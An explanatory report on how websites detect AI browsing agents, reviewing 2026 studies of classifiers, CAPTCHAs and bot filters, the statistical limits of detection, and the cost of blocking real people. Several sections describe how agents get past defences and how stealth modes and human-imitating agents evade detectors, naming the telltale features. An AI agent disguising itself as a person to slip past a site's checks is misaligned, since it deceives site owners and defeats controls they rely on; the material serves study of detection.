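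Trusted Agent Delegation questions whether tight restrictions on agents will last, since consumers may choose an agent without them. This is a fair objection to restrictions that an agent's maker imposes. It is a weaker objection to a shop's own limits, which apply to every agent that visits, although customers can switch to a more permissive shop.

A public page without accounts is the hardest case. Reading is the only action, and a single reading does almost no harm, so the gateway has no action to forbid. The harm comes from many readings together, which the gateway cannot trace to any one visitor. If the shop cut its allowance from a hundred prices a day to ten, the rival copying 40,000 products would need 4,000 addresses instead of 400, but a shopper comparing eleven grinders would exceed the limit. Anonymous credentials could eventually improve this trade-off, but until most visitors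 carry them, a shop that required them would turn away most of its customers. Cloudflare expects that if present defences weaken, more sites will require an account before they show anything. Those sites could then count how much each account reads, but their pages would no longer be public.

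## Do agents leave traffic that sets them apart from people?

A site open to everyone has no accounts to check, and most of its visitors carry no credentials, so it has to tell agents from people by the traces they leave. Three academic studies published in May and June 2026 measured how well this works. Each team set up its own website, sent agents and people to it, and trained a classifier on what the site recorded. All three classifiers sorted the visitors almost perfectly. The scores are less reassuring than they look, partly because the tests were easier than a real shop's task and few of the agents were trying to pass for people.

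### Seven agents and 56 students

Wang and colleagues ran the largest of the three tests, which they used to train their classifier, FP-Agent. They tested seven browsing agents: OpenAI's Atlas browser and ChatGPT Agent, Claude for Chrome, Comet, Meta's Manus, and the open-source tools Browser Use and Skyvern. Each agent made 1,000 visits, divided among three tasks: booking a flight, shopping, and reading and answering a forum thread. For comparison, 56 undergraduates did each task about three times on their own computers, for a total of 546 sessions.

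Every visitor received a separate copy of the site at a random address, so the researchers knew who had made each visit. The site's script recorded 418 browser features, such as fonts and screen size, and 50 behavioural features, such as the time between keystrokes. The researchers trained a model made of decision trees to sort sessions into eight classes, one for each of the seven agents and one for people, and tested it on the 20% of sessions they had held back.

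The results are F1 scores, which combine precision and recall. Precision is the share of visits assigned to a class that really belong to it. Recall is the share of the class's visits that the classifier finds.

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The F1 score combines precision and recall. A classifier with a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.6 scores 0.72, and a perfect one scores 1. With several classes, the reported figure is an average across them. FP-Agent scored 0.82 using browser features alone, 0.9994 using behaviour alone and 1.0 using both.

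Browser features did worse because Atlas, Browser Use and Claude had the same browser fingerprint on the researchers' Mac. That fingerprint appeared most often with Atlas in the training data, so the classifier labelled all three as Atlas. This mistake would not matter to a shop that forbids every agent, but agents that share a fingerprint with people would be a bigger problem. No agent did so in this experiment, but the agents that ran locally used the researchers' machines, while the students used their own. Wang and colleagues warn that such overlap could still occur in practice. An agent working in its user's own browser would be an obvious case.

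### What gave the agents away

The students typed much more slowly and less evenly than any agent. Browser Use, Skyvern and Manus pressed keys one at a time, with average gaps of 1.4 to 9.5 milliseconds between keys. Manus held each key longest, at 53 milliseconds, and still typed roughly 220 words a minute. The students also often pressed one key before releasing the previous one. None of the 50 features measured this overlap, so a later classifier could add it.

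The other four agents usually entered text without individual keystrokes. ChatGPT Agent, Atlas and Comet pasted it. ChatGPT Agent used Ctrl+V even when its browser reported running on a Mac, where the shortcut is Command+V. Claude changed the contents of a field directly. When the forum task's instructions called for keystrokes, only Claude of the four switched to typing, with gaps of less than a millisecond between keystrokes.

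Pointer movement separated agents from people even more clearly. When a student clicked a button, the page first received a stream of pointer positions along a slightly curved path, whereas an agent's click came immediately after a single position at the button itself. The curvature of the path was among the classifier's most useful features.

Scrolling was a weaker clue. All the agents moved the page in jumps. Skyvern and Manus tended to jump straight to the element they needed, which suggests that they worked from the page's underlying structure. Others moved down in short bursts, as a system working from successive screenshots might. The students generally scrolled for longer and further than the agents, but ChatGPT Agent scrolled for even longer and further than the students, so a rule that looked for short scrolls would miss it.

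Most of these habits come from the software that carries out the model's decisions. Skyvern's published code, for example, inserts all but the last 20 characters of a long text directly and types the rest with a fixed delay of 10 milliseconds. A developer could quickly change that delay without changing the language model. The differences are large today because most developers care more about speed and reliability than about making their agents look human.

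### New tasks, short visits and unknown agents

Wang and colleagues also trained FP-Agent on two of the three tasks and tested it on the third.

| Features | F1, all tasks seen | F1, forum unseen | F1, flights unseen | F1, shopping unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | 0.9994 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.74 |
| Browser and behaviour | 1.0 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

Behaviour alone became much less reliable because the classifier had partly learned to recognise the task. An agent that fills in a long flight form produces different events from one that reads a forum. This matters for a filtering company because it does not design the layouts of its customers' sites. The scores do not show how often the classifier confused agents with people and how often it confused one agent with another.

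The combined classifier held up better, and the researchers credit browser features, which don't depend on the task. But the same few lab computers appeared in both training and testing, so the classifier could have recognised Comet partly by the laptop it ran on. On the open web, a local agent usually runs on a computer that wasn't in the training data, so accuracy could drop more there than the table shows.

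Detection also takes time. The researchers tested FP-Agent on the first 5 seconds of behaviour, then the first 10, and so on up to three minutes. Accuracy levelled off after about one minute when browser features were included, and after about three minutes with behaviour alone. Most agents needed about three minutes to finish a task, so a shop that relied on behaviour alone would get its most accurate result at about the time the agent placed the order.

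FP-Agent can also identify only the agents in its training data. It assigns every visit to one of eight classes, so it would label a new agent as either a person or one of the seven agents it was trained on. Wang and colleagues think some of the differences between agents and people may carry over to new agents, but they did not test this. It is plausible for the pointer jumps. They recommend adding each new agent to the training data, which requires someone to notice it first.

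The researchers also compared FP-Agent with Cloudflare's free controls for AI bots, which stopped only one of the seven agents, Manus, from completing the tasks. Manus is on Cloudflare's list of verified bots, so Cloudflare probably recognised it from what it declared about itself. Cloudflare also blocked some requests from ClaudeBot and Perplexity-User, but these came from the agent makers' servers, and the browsers doing the tasks carried on. FP-Agent detected all seven agents, but the comparison is uneven because it had trained on hundreds of visits by each agent, while the free controls are aimed mainly at crawlers. Still, the result shows that switching on the free controls gives a small site little protection against these agents.

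### Nine defended sites

Fayolle and colleagues tested a wider range of defences that sites already use. They set up ten websites, nine with different protections and one with none, and sent 12 tools to them in January and February 2026. Three of the tools were simple scrapers, three were frameworks for automating a browser, and six were agents: OpenClaw (an open-source assistant that runs on the user's computer), Claude for Chrome, Crawl4AI, Browser Use, ChatGPT Agent and Skyvern. On each visit, the tool had to open the page and submit a short form. Of 1,449 visits, 1,383 produced usable data.

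| Defence | Agents stopped | Other tools stopped |
|---|---|---|
| robots.txt, or a filter on User-Agent strings | None | One scraper |
| Anubis (proof of work) | None | All three scrapers |
| reCAPTCHA v3 (Google's background check) | Skyvern; Browser Use in stealth mode; Crawl4AI in both its anti-detection modes | All three scrapers |
| Prosopo (a CAPTCHA) | Crawl4AI; Browser Use; Claude with one of two models; Skyvern ran out of time | All six |
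| Turnstile (Cloudflare's alternative to CAPTCHAs) | ChatGPT Agent; Crawl4AI in stealth mode | All six |
| Cloudflare's free bot filter and AI-bot block | Crawl4AI in default mode; Browser Use in stealth mode | None |

Robots.txt stopped one scraper, Scrapy, which obeys the file unless its user changes a setting. Proof of work stopped only tools that cannot run a page's scripts, because an agent's browser solves the puzzle just as a person's does. Cloudflare's free filter let the other two scrapers and cURL through, and the researchers concluded from their logs that it blocked only traffic from known data centres.

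The CAPTCHA was the most effective single defence against agents. One of the two combined configurations added robots.txt, a User-Agent filter and proof of work to the CAPTCHA, but it kept out the same agents as the CAPTCHA alone.

Only OpenClaw and Claude for Chrome, when the latter ran on Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 model, got past every defence, including both combinations. Some of the failures had little to do with the defence. Claude for Chrome refused to attempt the CAPTCHA 20 times, citing safety guidelines against bypassing such checks, and Fayolle and colleagues counted these visits as blocked. A site that depends on such refusals is trusting the agent's maker, much as it does with robots.txt. Blocks that depended on a model's limited skill may not last. Browser Use, for instance, found the right part of the CAPTCHA but failed to click it.

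### Why stealth modes backfired

Some tools offer a stealth mode meant to hide automation. Browser Use's hosted version passed reCAPTCHA and Cloudflare's free filter in its normal mode but failed both in stealth mode. Normal mode used the residential proxies described earlier, whereas in stealth mode the agent connected directly from data centres, and the share of its addresses marked as hosting rose from 2% to 98%. The researchers could not tell whether the company intended this.

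Crawl4AI's stealth mode made its traffic inconsistent. Besides the invalid notification setting mentioned earlier, the mode altered the User-Agent string and made requests appear to come from links on outside websites that Crawl4AI had never visited. The TLS fingerprint stayed much the same, so these changes added contradictions without hiding the connection. Turnstile let Crawl4AI through in its default mode but stopped it in stealth mode.

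Cloudflare's free filter, however, blocked Crawl4AI in its default mode but let the stealth version through. Most of the faults also look like engineering mistakes that a competent developer could fix. The experiment is therefore good evidence that hiding is hard to do well, but weaker evidence that it will keep failing.

### What a single visit reveals

An agent that passes a defence may still leave recognisable traces, since the defence may not use them. Fayolle and colleagues therefore trained classifiers to identify whether each visit came from a person or from a particular tool, without using typing or pointer-movement data. After excluding the simple scrapers, they had 1,370 visits.

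| Information used | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| IP address and network | 60% |
| TLS fingerprint | 45% |
| IP address and TLS fingerprint | 81% |
| Browser fingerprint | 93% |
| All of these | 99.3% |

With all the features included, the classifier made about two mistakes in each test of 274 visits. Unlike FP-Agent, it did not need to wait for the visitor to act. But a gateway that must decide before serving the page cannot use most browser attributes, and the classifier scored only 81% with just the IP address and TLS fingerprint.

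Nearly all the errors behind the 81% figure involved agents that ran locally. The IP address and TLS fingerprint identified hosted agents perfectly, because each company runs its agents on a uniform set of machines. The local agents used the same connection as the people in the study and often the same version of Chrome, so the classifier could tell them apart from people only by their browser fingerprints.

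Surprisingly, browser fingerprints separated Claude for Chrome from a person using Chrome on the same computer. There may be real differences, for example in how an extension affects the browser. But the recorded attributes also included window size, battery state and storage in use. If the researchers recorded many of Claude's visits in one sitting, those visits could resemble each other for reasons unrelated to Claude, and a random split would put some of them in the training set and others in the test set. A fairer test would train on one week's visits and test on visits from the next week or from a different computer.

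The human baseline was also narrow, consisting of 40 visits that the researchers made themselves, using Chrome and Firefox on two Linux machines. Because the local agents ran on the same two machines, the classifier could not identify them by their hardware, a strength that FP-Agent lacks. But human visits from only two machines gave the classifier very little data on how much people's browsers vary.

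### Six agents on one test site

Kang and colleagues designed their pages to expose differences in how agents perceive a website. Besides the hidden button described earlier, the site had two identical-looking forms, only one of which worked, a quiz whose visible answers contradicted the labels in the page's code, and a button that took 1.5 to 3 seconds to respond. For comparison with the six agents (AutoGen, Browser Use, Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT and Skyvern), the team recorded 30 people going through the same seven pages and 30 visits by each of three traditional crawlers.

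The researchers trained a classifier on 29 runs by each type of visitor and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this until every run had been tested. Used alone, request timing gave 86% accuracy, TLS 77%, headers 82% and behaviour 100%. Traditional crawlers were easy to recognise without behavioural data because they don't use a browser. But Gemini's network traces nearly matched those of Claude and ChatGPT, and the classifier never identified it correctly from TLS or from headers.

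The results were much weaker for a gateway that has to act early. After three requests, the combined classifier's F1 score was just over 0.6.

The perfect score for behaviour partly reflects the design of the test. Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT and Skyvern skipped the last page, which had a delayed response, in all 30 of their runs. The researchers had asked the human participants to complete all seven pages, and they counted which pages a visitor opened as a behavioural feature. The classifier could therefore have separated those four agents from people using page visits alone. The agents' typing and pointing would probably have distinguished them anyway, but a real shop has no fixed list of pages that every human customer visits.

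All 30 people used one of the researchers' laptops, which kept their own addresses out of the logs but gave them the same network fingerprint. Kang and colleagues checked how much this mattered by removing features that might identify a machine or a browser version. The F1 score for recognising people from TLS fell from 0.97 to 0.84, so the classifier had been relying partly on the laptop. The score from headers fell from 0.95 to 0.94, and the score from behaviour stayed at 1.0.

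### Where the studies agree

All three teams could distinguish every agent they tested from the people they tested by combining enough kinds of evidence. They agree that network traces work well against crawlers and many hosted agents but are not reliable alone, especially for an agent on the user's own computer. The evidence for that hardest case is thinner and comes from FP-Agent's pointer and typing data and from browser fingerprints from two Linux machines. None of the teams tested a visit in which a person and an agent take turns, as when a customer browses in Comet and then asks the assistant to fill in the delivery form.

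The human samples are too small and too uniform to show how often these classifiers would flag a real customer. The evidence about the agents is better, because their traces were consistent over hundreds of visits.

The studies disagree about how particular agents behave. In Wang and colleagues' data, ChatGPT Agent pasted its text and Claude for Chrome set field contents directly. Kang and colleagues recorded agents from the same two companies typing each character, with 40 to 70 keystrokes on some pages. This is probably because the studies tested different products. Wang's team used Anthropic's browser extension and OpenAI's hosted agent, while Kang's used each company's general computer-control model, and the current version of their paper lists GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5. A gateway trained to recognise "Claude" from one study's data would check for the wrong input behaviour in the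 other's.

Fingerprints also change over time. Fayolle and colleagues noticed changes in several tools during a four-month project, and ChatGPT Agent's browser fingerprint changed while Wang's team was testing it. No team trained a classifier on one version of an agent and tested it on the next. Kang and colleagues acknowledge this gap and expect their classifier to need regular updates. A routine software update could therefore lower a filter's detection rate even if the agent's maker wasn't trying to evade it.

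### A ceiling on detection

Probability theory gives an upper limit on how well any filter, whatever its design, could tell agents from people if agents came to resemble people more closely.

Let *x* stand for everything the gateway can observe about a visit, including its address, headers, fingerprints and movements. Let *p*(*x*) be the share of people's visits that look like *x*, and *q*(*x*) the share of agents' visits that do. The gateway's rule flags a visit that looks like *x* with probability *f*(*x*), which is 1 if it always flags such visits and 0 if it never does. If the site permits people and forbids agents, the detection rate *D* and the false positive rate *F* are

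*D* = Σ *f*(*x*) *q*(*x*)

*F* = Σ *f*(*x*) *p*(*x*)

where Σ means adding up over all possible values of *x*. Subtracting one from the other gives

*D* − *F* = Σ *f*(*x*) [*q*(*x*) − *p*(*x*)]

Each term is positive if the trace is more common among agents and negative if it is more common among people. The largest possible total therefore comes from a rule that always flags the first kind and never the second. That total is the sum of *q*(*x*) − *p*(*x*) over all the traces that are more common among agents, and mathematicians call it the total variation distance between the two distributions. It is 0 if agents and people produce every trace equally often, and 1 if they have no traces in common. No other rule can do better, so

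*D* − *F* ≤ total variation distance

If the distance is 0.2 and the site allows a false positive rate of 1%, the detection rate can be at most 21%. In the invented shop with 100 browsing agents and 29,900 human visitors, the best possible filter would catch at most 21 agents and flag 299 people. To catch 90 agents, it would have to flag at least 70% of the people.

More training data or a larger model cannot raise this ceiling, because it depends on the traffic the gateway observes. The gateway can raise it only by observing more, for instance by adding another kind of fingerprint or watching for longer. Extra information never reduces the distance, though it may not increase it much. The ceiling is likely to be low for a visitor that opens one page and leaves, since *x* then contains very little information.

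The inequality also implies that a classifier can catch nearly every agent and flag almost nobody else only if the distance between those two groups is close to 1. The tested agents' traffic in the three studies was therefore very different from that of the tested people in early 2026. That distance could later shrink, because an agent's developer controls *q* and can bring it closer to *p*.

The distance depends on the whole combination of traces, so copying one human habit isn't enough to reduce it. This is why Crawl4AI's partial disguise failed. The inequality also doesn't account for how practical an imitation is. Slowing an agent to human speed may be impractical for somebody who wants to copy 40,000 prices a day, while a shopper's agent that places one order can more easily tolerate the delay.

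### Agents that imitate people

Two studies from later in 2026 tested deliberate imitation and got different results. In *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026) recorded 1,025 sessions in which Claude operated Chrome through Playwright, a widely used browser automation library. They first tested the sessions on four detectors trained only to separate people from older kinds of bot. The detectors mistook 39.1%, 34.5%, 30.0% and 0% of the agent sessions for human ones.

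The researchers say detectors missed agents because they had no category for them. When agents were added to the training data as a third class, the detectors caught all of them. But the explanation is only partly convincing, since one of the four detectors missed no agents even without that category. A simpler explanation is that it is hard to predict how well a detector will handle a new kind of visitor from how well it handles familiar kinds.

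They then tested 1,274 further sessions at four levels of increasingly close imitation. At the highest level, the agent's pointer followed recorded human movements. The retrained detectors still caught every session, because Playwright passes actions to a page in a different pattern from a physical mouse, whatever path the pointer takes. Two features were enough to catch every agent: how often the page received pointer movements, and how much the length of clicks varied.

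This is strong evidence about agents that imitate people without changing the automation software, and Choudhary and colleagues limit their claim to that case. Many agent tools rely on Playwright or similar software, so the finding covers a good deal of current agent traffic, but not agents that control the browser in another way.

The human data are another weakness because they came from more than 14,000 sessions in which people solved visual CAPTCHAs, while the agents filled in forms, read articles and logged in to sites. The researchers repeated the test without typing and scrolling features, and the detectors still caught every agent. But solving a visual puzzle may involve much more pointer movement than reading a page, so how often the pointer moves could still depend on the task as well as the visitor. A person who reads a long article without touching the mouse might resemble the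 agents more than the puzzle-solvers did.

The same study shows why a detection rate means little on its own. A detector using a single feature caught every agent, but only because it labelled every visitor an agent, including all the people.

In November, *Are Web Agents Still Detectable?* (Nilforushan, Sugiura and colleagues, 2026) reported a contrary result. The study's agent imitated people in both its browser and its behaviour, and published agent detectors classified its behaviour as human. The two studies are compatible, because Choudhary and colleagues left in place the automation software that made their agents detectable. Together they suggest that the near-perfect detection scores of early 2026 depended on features that developers had not yet tried to remove.

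The imitator's traffic in the November result may still have differed from people's, because a detector can miss a difference it was never trained to look for. Nilforushan and colleagues report that the timing between actions could still distinguish such agents from people. A person pauses to read, hesitates over a choice and goes back, whereas an agent pauses while its model computes. A filter could look for this difference, at least on visits with enough actions to reveal a pattern. Developers could then make their agents' timing more like people's, and nobody has yet measured how much difference would remain.

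Making an agent imitate a person takes effort, so the developers who do it will mostly be those with something to gain from hiding. The maker of an ordinary shopping assistant may never bother if shops let it in, but a price monitor's operator who expects to be blocked has a much stronger reason to. A filter based on the traces agents leave is therefore likely to work best on agents that might have been willing to identify themselves, and a high average detection rate could hide a low rate for the visitors a shop most wants to keep out. Blocking ordinary assistants would also give their makers a reason to imitate people, as Amazon's dispute with Perplexity suggests.

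## How many legitimate visitors does a filter block?

The largest of the early 2026 tests compared agents with 56 people, too few to measure how often a filter would block a real customer. At a shop with a million visits a month, a filter could wrongly block thousands of people even if its error rate were too low to appear in such a test.

A filter can fail a legitimate visitor in two main ways. It can mistake a person for an agent, or it can recognise a permitted agent as an agent but treat it as forbidden. Jahn (2026), in *How to investigate bot-detection false positives*, calls the first a detection error and the second a policy problem. He also describes technical failures, such as when a visitor passes a challenge but the site loses the result. Cloudflare's *Changelog* describes another technical failure. For some requests between customers' programs, the bot filter judged Cloudflare's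 own internal connection instead of the original visitor's, and it wrongly refused some of those requests.

### People taken for agents

Suppose a shop that forbids agents receives 1,000,000 sessions, of which 2% are agents. Its filter has a detection rate of 95%, so it flags 19,000 of the 20,000 agents. The number of people it flags depends on the false positive rate:

| False positive rate | Agents flagged | People flagged | People as a share of all flagged |
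|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 19,000 | 9,800 | 34% |
| 0.1% | 19,000 | 980 | 5% |

In general, if agents make up a share *a* of sessions, the detection rate is *D* and the false positive rate is *F*, the share of flagged visitors who are people is

(1 − *a*)*F* / [(1 − *a*)*F* + *aD*]

The share of flagged visitors who are people can fall even if the filter stays the same. If agents grew to 20% of sessions, a filter with a 1% false positive rate would flag 190,000 agents and 8,000 people. People would make up only 4% of those flagged, but the shop would still turn away all 8,000 of them.

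### Permitted agents taken for forbidden ones

Now suppose the shop welcomes shoppers' agents and wants to block only abusive ones, such as programs that guess passwords. Of the 20,000 agents, 1,000 are abusive. A filter that catches 80% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the others blocks 800 abusive agents and 950 legitimate ones, so more than half of the agents it blocks are legitimate. To block only one legitimate agent for every ten abusive ones, the filter would need a false positive rate of about 0.4%. That would be difficult if both kinds of agent ran on the same software.

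The more permissive policy also blocks fewer people. Suppose the shop uses its first filter to detect agents and its second to select which of them to block. The 9,800 people wrongly flagged by the first filter would then go through the second. If the second filter also wrongly flagged 5% of them, the shop would block 490 people instead of 9,800.

### What a perfect score can show

The classifier that Wang and colleagues trained made no errors when it used browser and behavioural features together. But they tested it on only a fifth of their 546 human sessions, or about 109. If a filter's true false positive rate is *F*, the probability that it judges *n* independent human sessions without an error is (1 − *F*)^*n*. Setting this probability to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect score:

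*F* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. For 109 sessions, the limit is about 2.7%. A filter with that error rate would flag roughly 26,500 of the 980,000 people in the example, more than the total number of agents.

Even this limit is too low, because the sessions were not independent. Each student contributed several, and the researchers describe only an 80–20 split of the data, so the classifier had probably trained on other sessions by the students it was tested on. If the test amounted to no more than 56 independent observations, one per student, the limit rises to about 5%. For the study by Kang and colleagues, which had 30 human participants, the same calculation gives a limit of 9.5%.

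To support a claim that it blocks at most 0.1% of legitimate visitors, a filter would need to classify about 3,000 independent legitimate visitors without an error. Those visitors would also have to resemble the site's customers. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that undergraduates are a narrow group of internet users. A larger sample of undergraduates would not be any more representative.

### Measurements on live traffic and live sites

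*FP-Inconsistent* reports one of the few measured false positive rates for real users. Its rules flag contradictions in a browser's fingerprint, and they correctly passed 96.84% of real user traffic, a false positive rate of about 3.2%. At that rate, a shop would flag about 31,000 of the 980,000 people. The rules also caught 48% of the bot traffic that had evaded DataDome's detector and 45% of the traffic that had evaded BotD. The false positive rate applies only to the paper's own rules and does not measure how often the two commercial detectors flag people.

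Independent measurements of how often commercial filters block people are scarce. An outsider can send bots to a protected site and count how many get through, but only the site and its filtering company have records of everyone who was turned away, and even they may not know which of those visitors were people. DataDome, which sells challenges, points out that a tool that blocks suspects outright cannot detect its own false positives, whereas a challenge gives feedback because people can pass it. But a challenge reveals a mistake only when the person passes. If a blind customer fails a visual puzzle and leaves, the filter may count her as a bot, and its measured false positive rate will be too low.

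In the largest independent study of blocking, *Detecting Bot Detection*, Gundelach, Mühlhauser and Herrmann (2026) visited the home pages of 10,000 popular websites with automated browsers of the kind researchers use to study online tracking. They used Chromium (the open-source browser behind Chrome) and Firefox, each with and without a visible window. Headless Chromium, which runs without a window, received an error code typical of blocking on 15.2% of sites, compared with 6.8% to 7.2% for the other three set-ups.

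Gundelach and colleagues attribute 82% of the blocked sites to bot detection, either because the response matched a known filtering product or because the site blocked some of the four browsers and admitted others. The rest could be faults or country restrictions. Blocking varied widely by the company delivering the site. Of the sites served by Cloudflare, 37% blocked at least one of the four browsers, compared with 5% of those on Google's network.

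Headless Chromium did worse mainly because it identifies itself as "HeadlessChrome" by default. The researchers retried the sites that had refused only this browser, changing the name to "Chrome" in the request headers. Of the 784 sites that responded, 590 (75%) now served the page. Blocking at those 590 sites had depended on an honest declaration that any scraper could remove.

These percentages are not false positive rates for people, because the browsers were automated. They also ran in a data centre, and both factors probably raised the number of blocks. Some of the sites may forbid automated visits, so blocking the browsers there would have been correct. About half of the blocked sites showed a Cloudflare challenge page, which a person might have passed.

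### Who gets blocked

An average false positive rate also doesn't show whether a filter blocks some groups of legitimate visitors more often than others. If a filter blocked every user of a browser used by 0.1% of legitimate visitors, and nobody else, its overall false positive rate would be 0.1%, but the rate for those users would be 100%.

Hale, in *Cloudflare admits security tool is blocking some challenger browsers*, reported that Cloudflare's checks were keeping users of Pale Moon, Falkon, SeaMonkey and an older version of Firefox out of some sites, and that similar complaints went back to 2015. Cloudflare's own figures, given by Lee and Payne in *Announcing the Cloudflare Browser Developer Program*, put the combined share of five browsers at 94%. The remaining 6%, whose users could be at risk of being blocked, is split among more than 100 others, including browsers built into games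 consoles, classroom displays and social media apps. Lee and Payne concede that a filter that accepts only the majority's behaviour may exclude legitimate users, but they warn that relaxing the checks gives attackers more opportunity.

People who use assistive technology face a similar problem. Screen readers, which turn a page into speech or braille, are usually operated from a keyboard. *CAPTCHA, when security takes precedence over accessibility* (2025), a Luxembourg government article on accessibilite.public.lu, warns that invisible checks of mouse movement can misjudge these users. Wang and colleagues' classifier relied partly on the curve of the pointer's path, but a person who never uses the mouse leaves no path. Wang and colleagues report no separate results for screen reader users, so the error rate for this group is unknown.

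A blind visitor whom the filter wrongly flags may be unable to get past a visual puzzle. WebAIM's *Screen Reader User Survey #10 Results* covers 1,539 screen reader users surveyed in December 2023 and January 2024. CAPTCHAs ranked first among the web's most problematic items in that survey, according to a summary by the University of Rochester. In September 2025 the Luxembourg government found CAPTCHAs on 101 of 821 public websites, and 53 of those could ask visitors to recognise objects in pictures.

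Some disabled people also rely on AI to use websites. In WebAIM's *Screen Reader User Survey #11 Results*, from July and August 2026, 40.6% of 1,780 respondents said they commonly used AI for guidance in an online task. This does not show how many let an agent operate their browser, because guidance may only mean asking a chatbot what a page contains, and WebAIM did not control who took part. But a rule against all agents could remove a tool that lets a blind customer use the shop.

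Shared addresses cause another kind of error. Many internet providers have too few addresses for their customers, so they put hundreds or thousands of customers behind one. In *One IP address, many users*, Giotsas and Fayed used Cloudflare's traffic data to compare these addresses with others. On average, Cloudflare's scores labelled 7% of requests from shared addresses as bots, compared with 13.1% from other addresses. Yet sites applied rate limits to the shared addresses three times as often, probably because the combined traffic of ordinary people exceeded a limit meant for one person.

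A filter that avoids classification can therefore still produce false positives. These most affect users in regions with few IP addresses per user, including much of Africa and South Asia. Giotsas and Fayed give no comparable figure for VPN users, who also share addresses.

Crude rules also catch permitted software. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, warns that one of its bot rules blocks clients whose User-Agent string does not look like a browser's. The rule blocks mobile apps unless the site adds an exception. It would also block a feed reader, a program that collects new posts from websites, if the program identified itself by its own name. Cloudflare says its rules flag some genuine Google and Microsoft services as impostors because those services don't use the address ranges of the companies' search crawlers.

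Agents that work for customers run into checks designed around human limits. Gradient's *The Web Is Too Human for Agents* (2026) describes a common security rule that flags an account if it logs in from New York and then from Singapore 20 minutes later. A hosted agent can trigger this rule because its maker runs servers on several continents. Gradient invests in companies that build agents for health care, finance and logistics, so it has a stake in the complaint. Gradient gives no figure for how often such checks stop an agent, but the mechanism is plausible.

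### When blocking pays

A site has to weigh these errors against the abuse it would otherwise admit. Let *p* be the probability that a particular visitor is abusive, given everything the gateway has observed. Let *C*_block be the cost of blocking a legitimate visitor and *C*_miss the cost of admitting an abusive one. Blocking has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*C*_block, and admitting has an expected cost of *pC*_miss. Blocking is cheaper when

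*pC*_miss > (1 − *p*)*C*_block

which rearranges to

*p* > *C*_block / (*C*_block + *C*_miss)

Suppose the shop loses $5 of profit when it turns away a customer, and $0.05 when a rival's program reads a product page. The threshold is 5/5.05, or 99%, so the shop should block a visitor only if the visitor is almost certainly abusive. The filter that blocked 800 abusive agents and 950 legitimate ones is far below this threshold, because only 46% of the agents it blocked were abusive. It would save the shop $40 and cost it $4,750.

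A login page can justify a much stricter filter. If an attacker who gets into an account costs the shop $500, the threshold drops to 5/505, or about 1%. In the example, 5% of agents are abusive, so the shop could sensibly refuse all agents at login while letting them read product pages. These costs are invented. Real ones are hard to estimate, particularly for scraping, because a single page is worth almost nothing but a full copy of the catalogue may be worth a lot.

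A bot score cannot be used as *p*, the probability that a visitor is abusive, because it measures only automation. If 5% of agents are abusive, a visitor with a score of 1 may have only about a 5% chance of being abusive. If wrongly blocking a visitor costs the shop $5, blocking every agent would pay only when an abusive visit costs the shop more than $95.

The shop's costs also leave out most of what the blocked visitor loses. A shopper who cannot buy a coffee grinder goes elsewhere, but someone who cannot use a benefits office's website may have no alternative. Laws can make an organisation bear part of that loss. According to accessibilite.public.lu, a public or private organisation in Luxembourg could face sanctions under rules in force since June 2025 if its contact form has an inaccessible CAPTCHA.

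### Challenges, delays and charges

Softer responses reduce the cost of a mistake, so a site can use them at a lower probability of abuse. They also shift the cost between the site, the person and the agent:

| Response | Person taken for an agent | Permitted agent | Abusive agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block | Loses access | Loses access | Must find a new disguise |
| Challenge | Spends time, or loses access if unable to solve it | May refuse, fail or need its user's help | Must solve it or pay for a solution |
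| Slower service | Waits | Waits | Loses more time the more pages it opens |
| Charge | Has to pay or leave | Passes the cost to its user | Pays more the more pages it opens |

Suppose 5% of legitimate visitors give up when they meet a challenge, and half of abusive visitors pass it. Challenging a legitimate visitor then costs the shop an average of $0.25 in lost profit, and challenging an abusive one saves it $0.025. A challenge is therefore better than admitting the visitor when the probability of abuse exceeds 0.25/(0.25 + 0.025), or 91%, whereas a block is better than admitting the visitor only above 99%. This calculation ignores the customers' time. If each of the 9,800 wrongly flagged people spent 30 seconds on a challenge, they would lose about 80 hours in total.

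Challenges are less helpful to a permitted agent, which may refuse to attempt them, as Claude for Chrome sometimes did with a CAPTCHA. An agent could pass the CAPTCHA to its user, but a shopper who has to come back and solve one at every shop gains little from using an agent. Some blind people do the reverse and ask a language model to solve CAPTCHAs for them.

Proof of work doesn't require visitors to see or hear anything, and they usually don't have to do anything, so it seems the least burdensome response for people a filter has flagged by mistake. The Luxembourg government says the calculation takes an ordinary user a few seconds, though it may take longer on an old phone. But proof of work does little to protect a site from browsing agents, because they can complete the calculation too.

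Gradient argues that sites should serve agents, limit what they may do and charge for access instead of blocking them. In the example, a fee of five cents would cover the shop's loss from an abusive visit, and many shoppers would probably let an assistant pay it. But a person mistaken for an agent would have to pay to look at a grinder, and most would presumably leave.

A site can also respond more narrowly. Cloudflare now lets customers set separate rules for each of the most widely used personal agents. Another tool shows which account a recognised assistant was acting for when it logged in or signed up, so a site can restrict that account without blocking everyone else who uses the assistant. Assistants that Cloudflare does not recognise still appear as ordinary traffic. Cloudflare also lets sites run one of its newer behavioural checks in a monitoring mode that leaves the bot score unchanged.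 A site could use this mode to find out how many paying customers the check would flag before letting it affect anyone.

### Appeals

An appeal can correct a wrongful block if the visitor knows that a filter caused it and whom to ask. In February 2025, a user of the Pale Moon browser who could not get past the checks on SourceForge, a site that hosts software projects, opened a support ticket. SourceForge's staff changed some of their rules for showing Cloudflare challenges, and the user got back in. Cloudflare did not have to do anything, so at least some wrongful blocks come from settings that a site owner can correct.

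Hale reported that other users, whose browsers failed Cloudflare's checks, could report the problem directly only on its forums, which Cloudflare did not seem to monitor actively. In *Cloudflare Accused of Blocking Niche Browsers*, a post on the technology news site Slashdot, BenFenner complained that one episode of blocking in early 2025 had lasted more than six weeks and that Cloudflare had asked browser developers to sign broad non-disclosure agreements. Cloudflare's programme for browser developers has since given them a direct channel to its engineers. This could fix a problem for all of a browser's users at once, but users cannot join the programme themselves.

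Radware, another filtering company, lets visitors report a false positive from the block page and says this restores their access without help from its staff. That is much faster than a support ticket, but a bot could submit the same report, so Radware would need some other way to distinguish bots from legitimate visitors.

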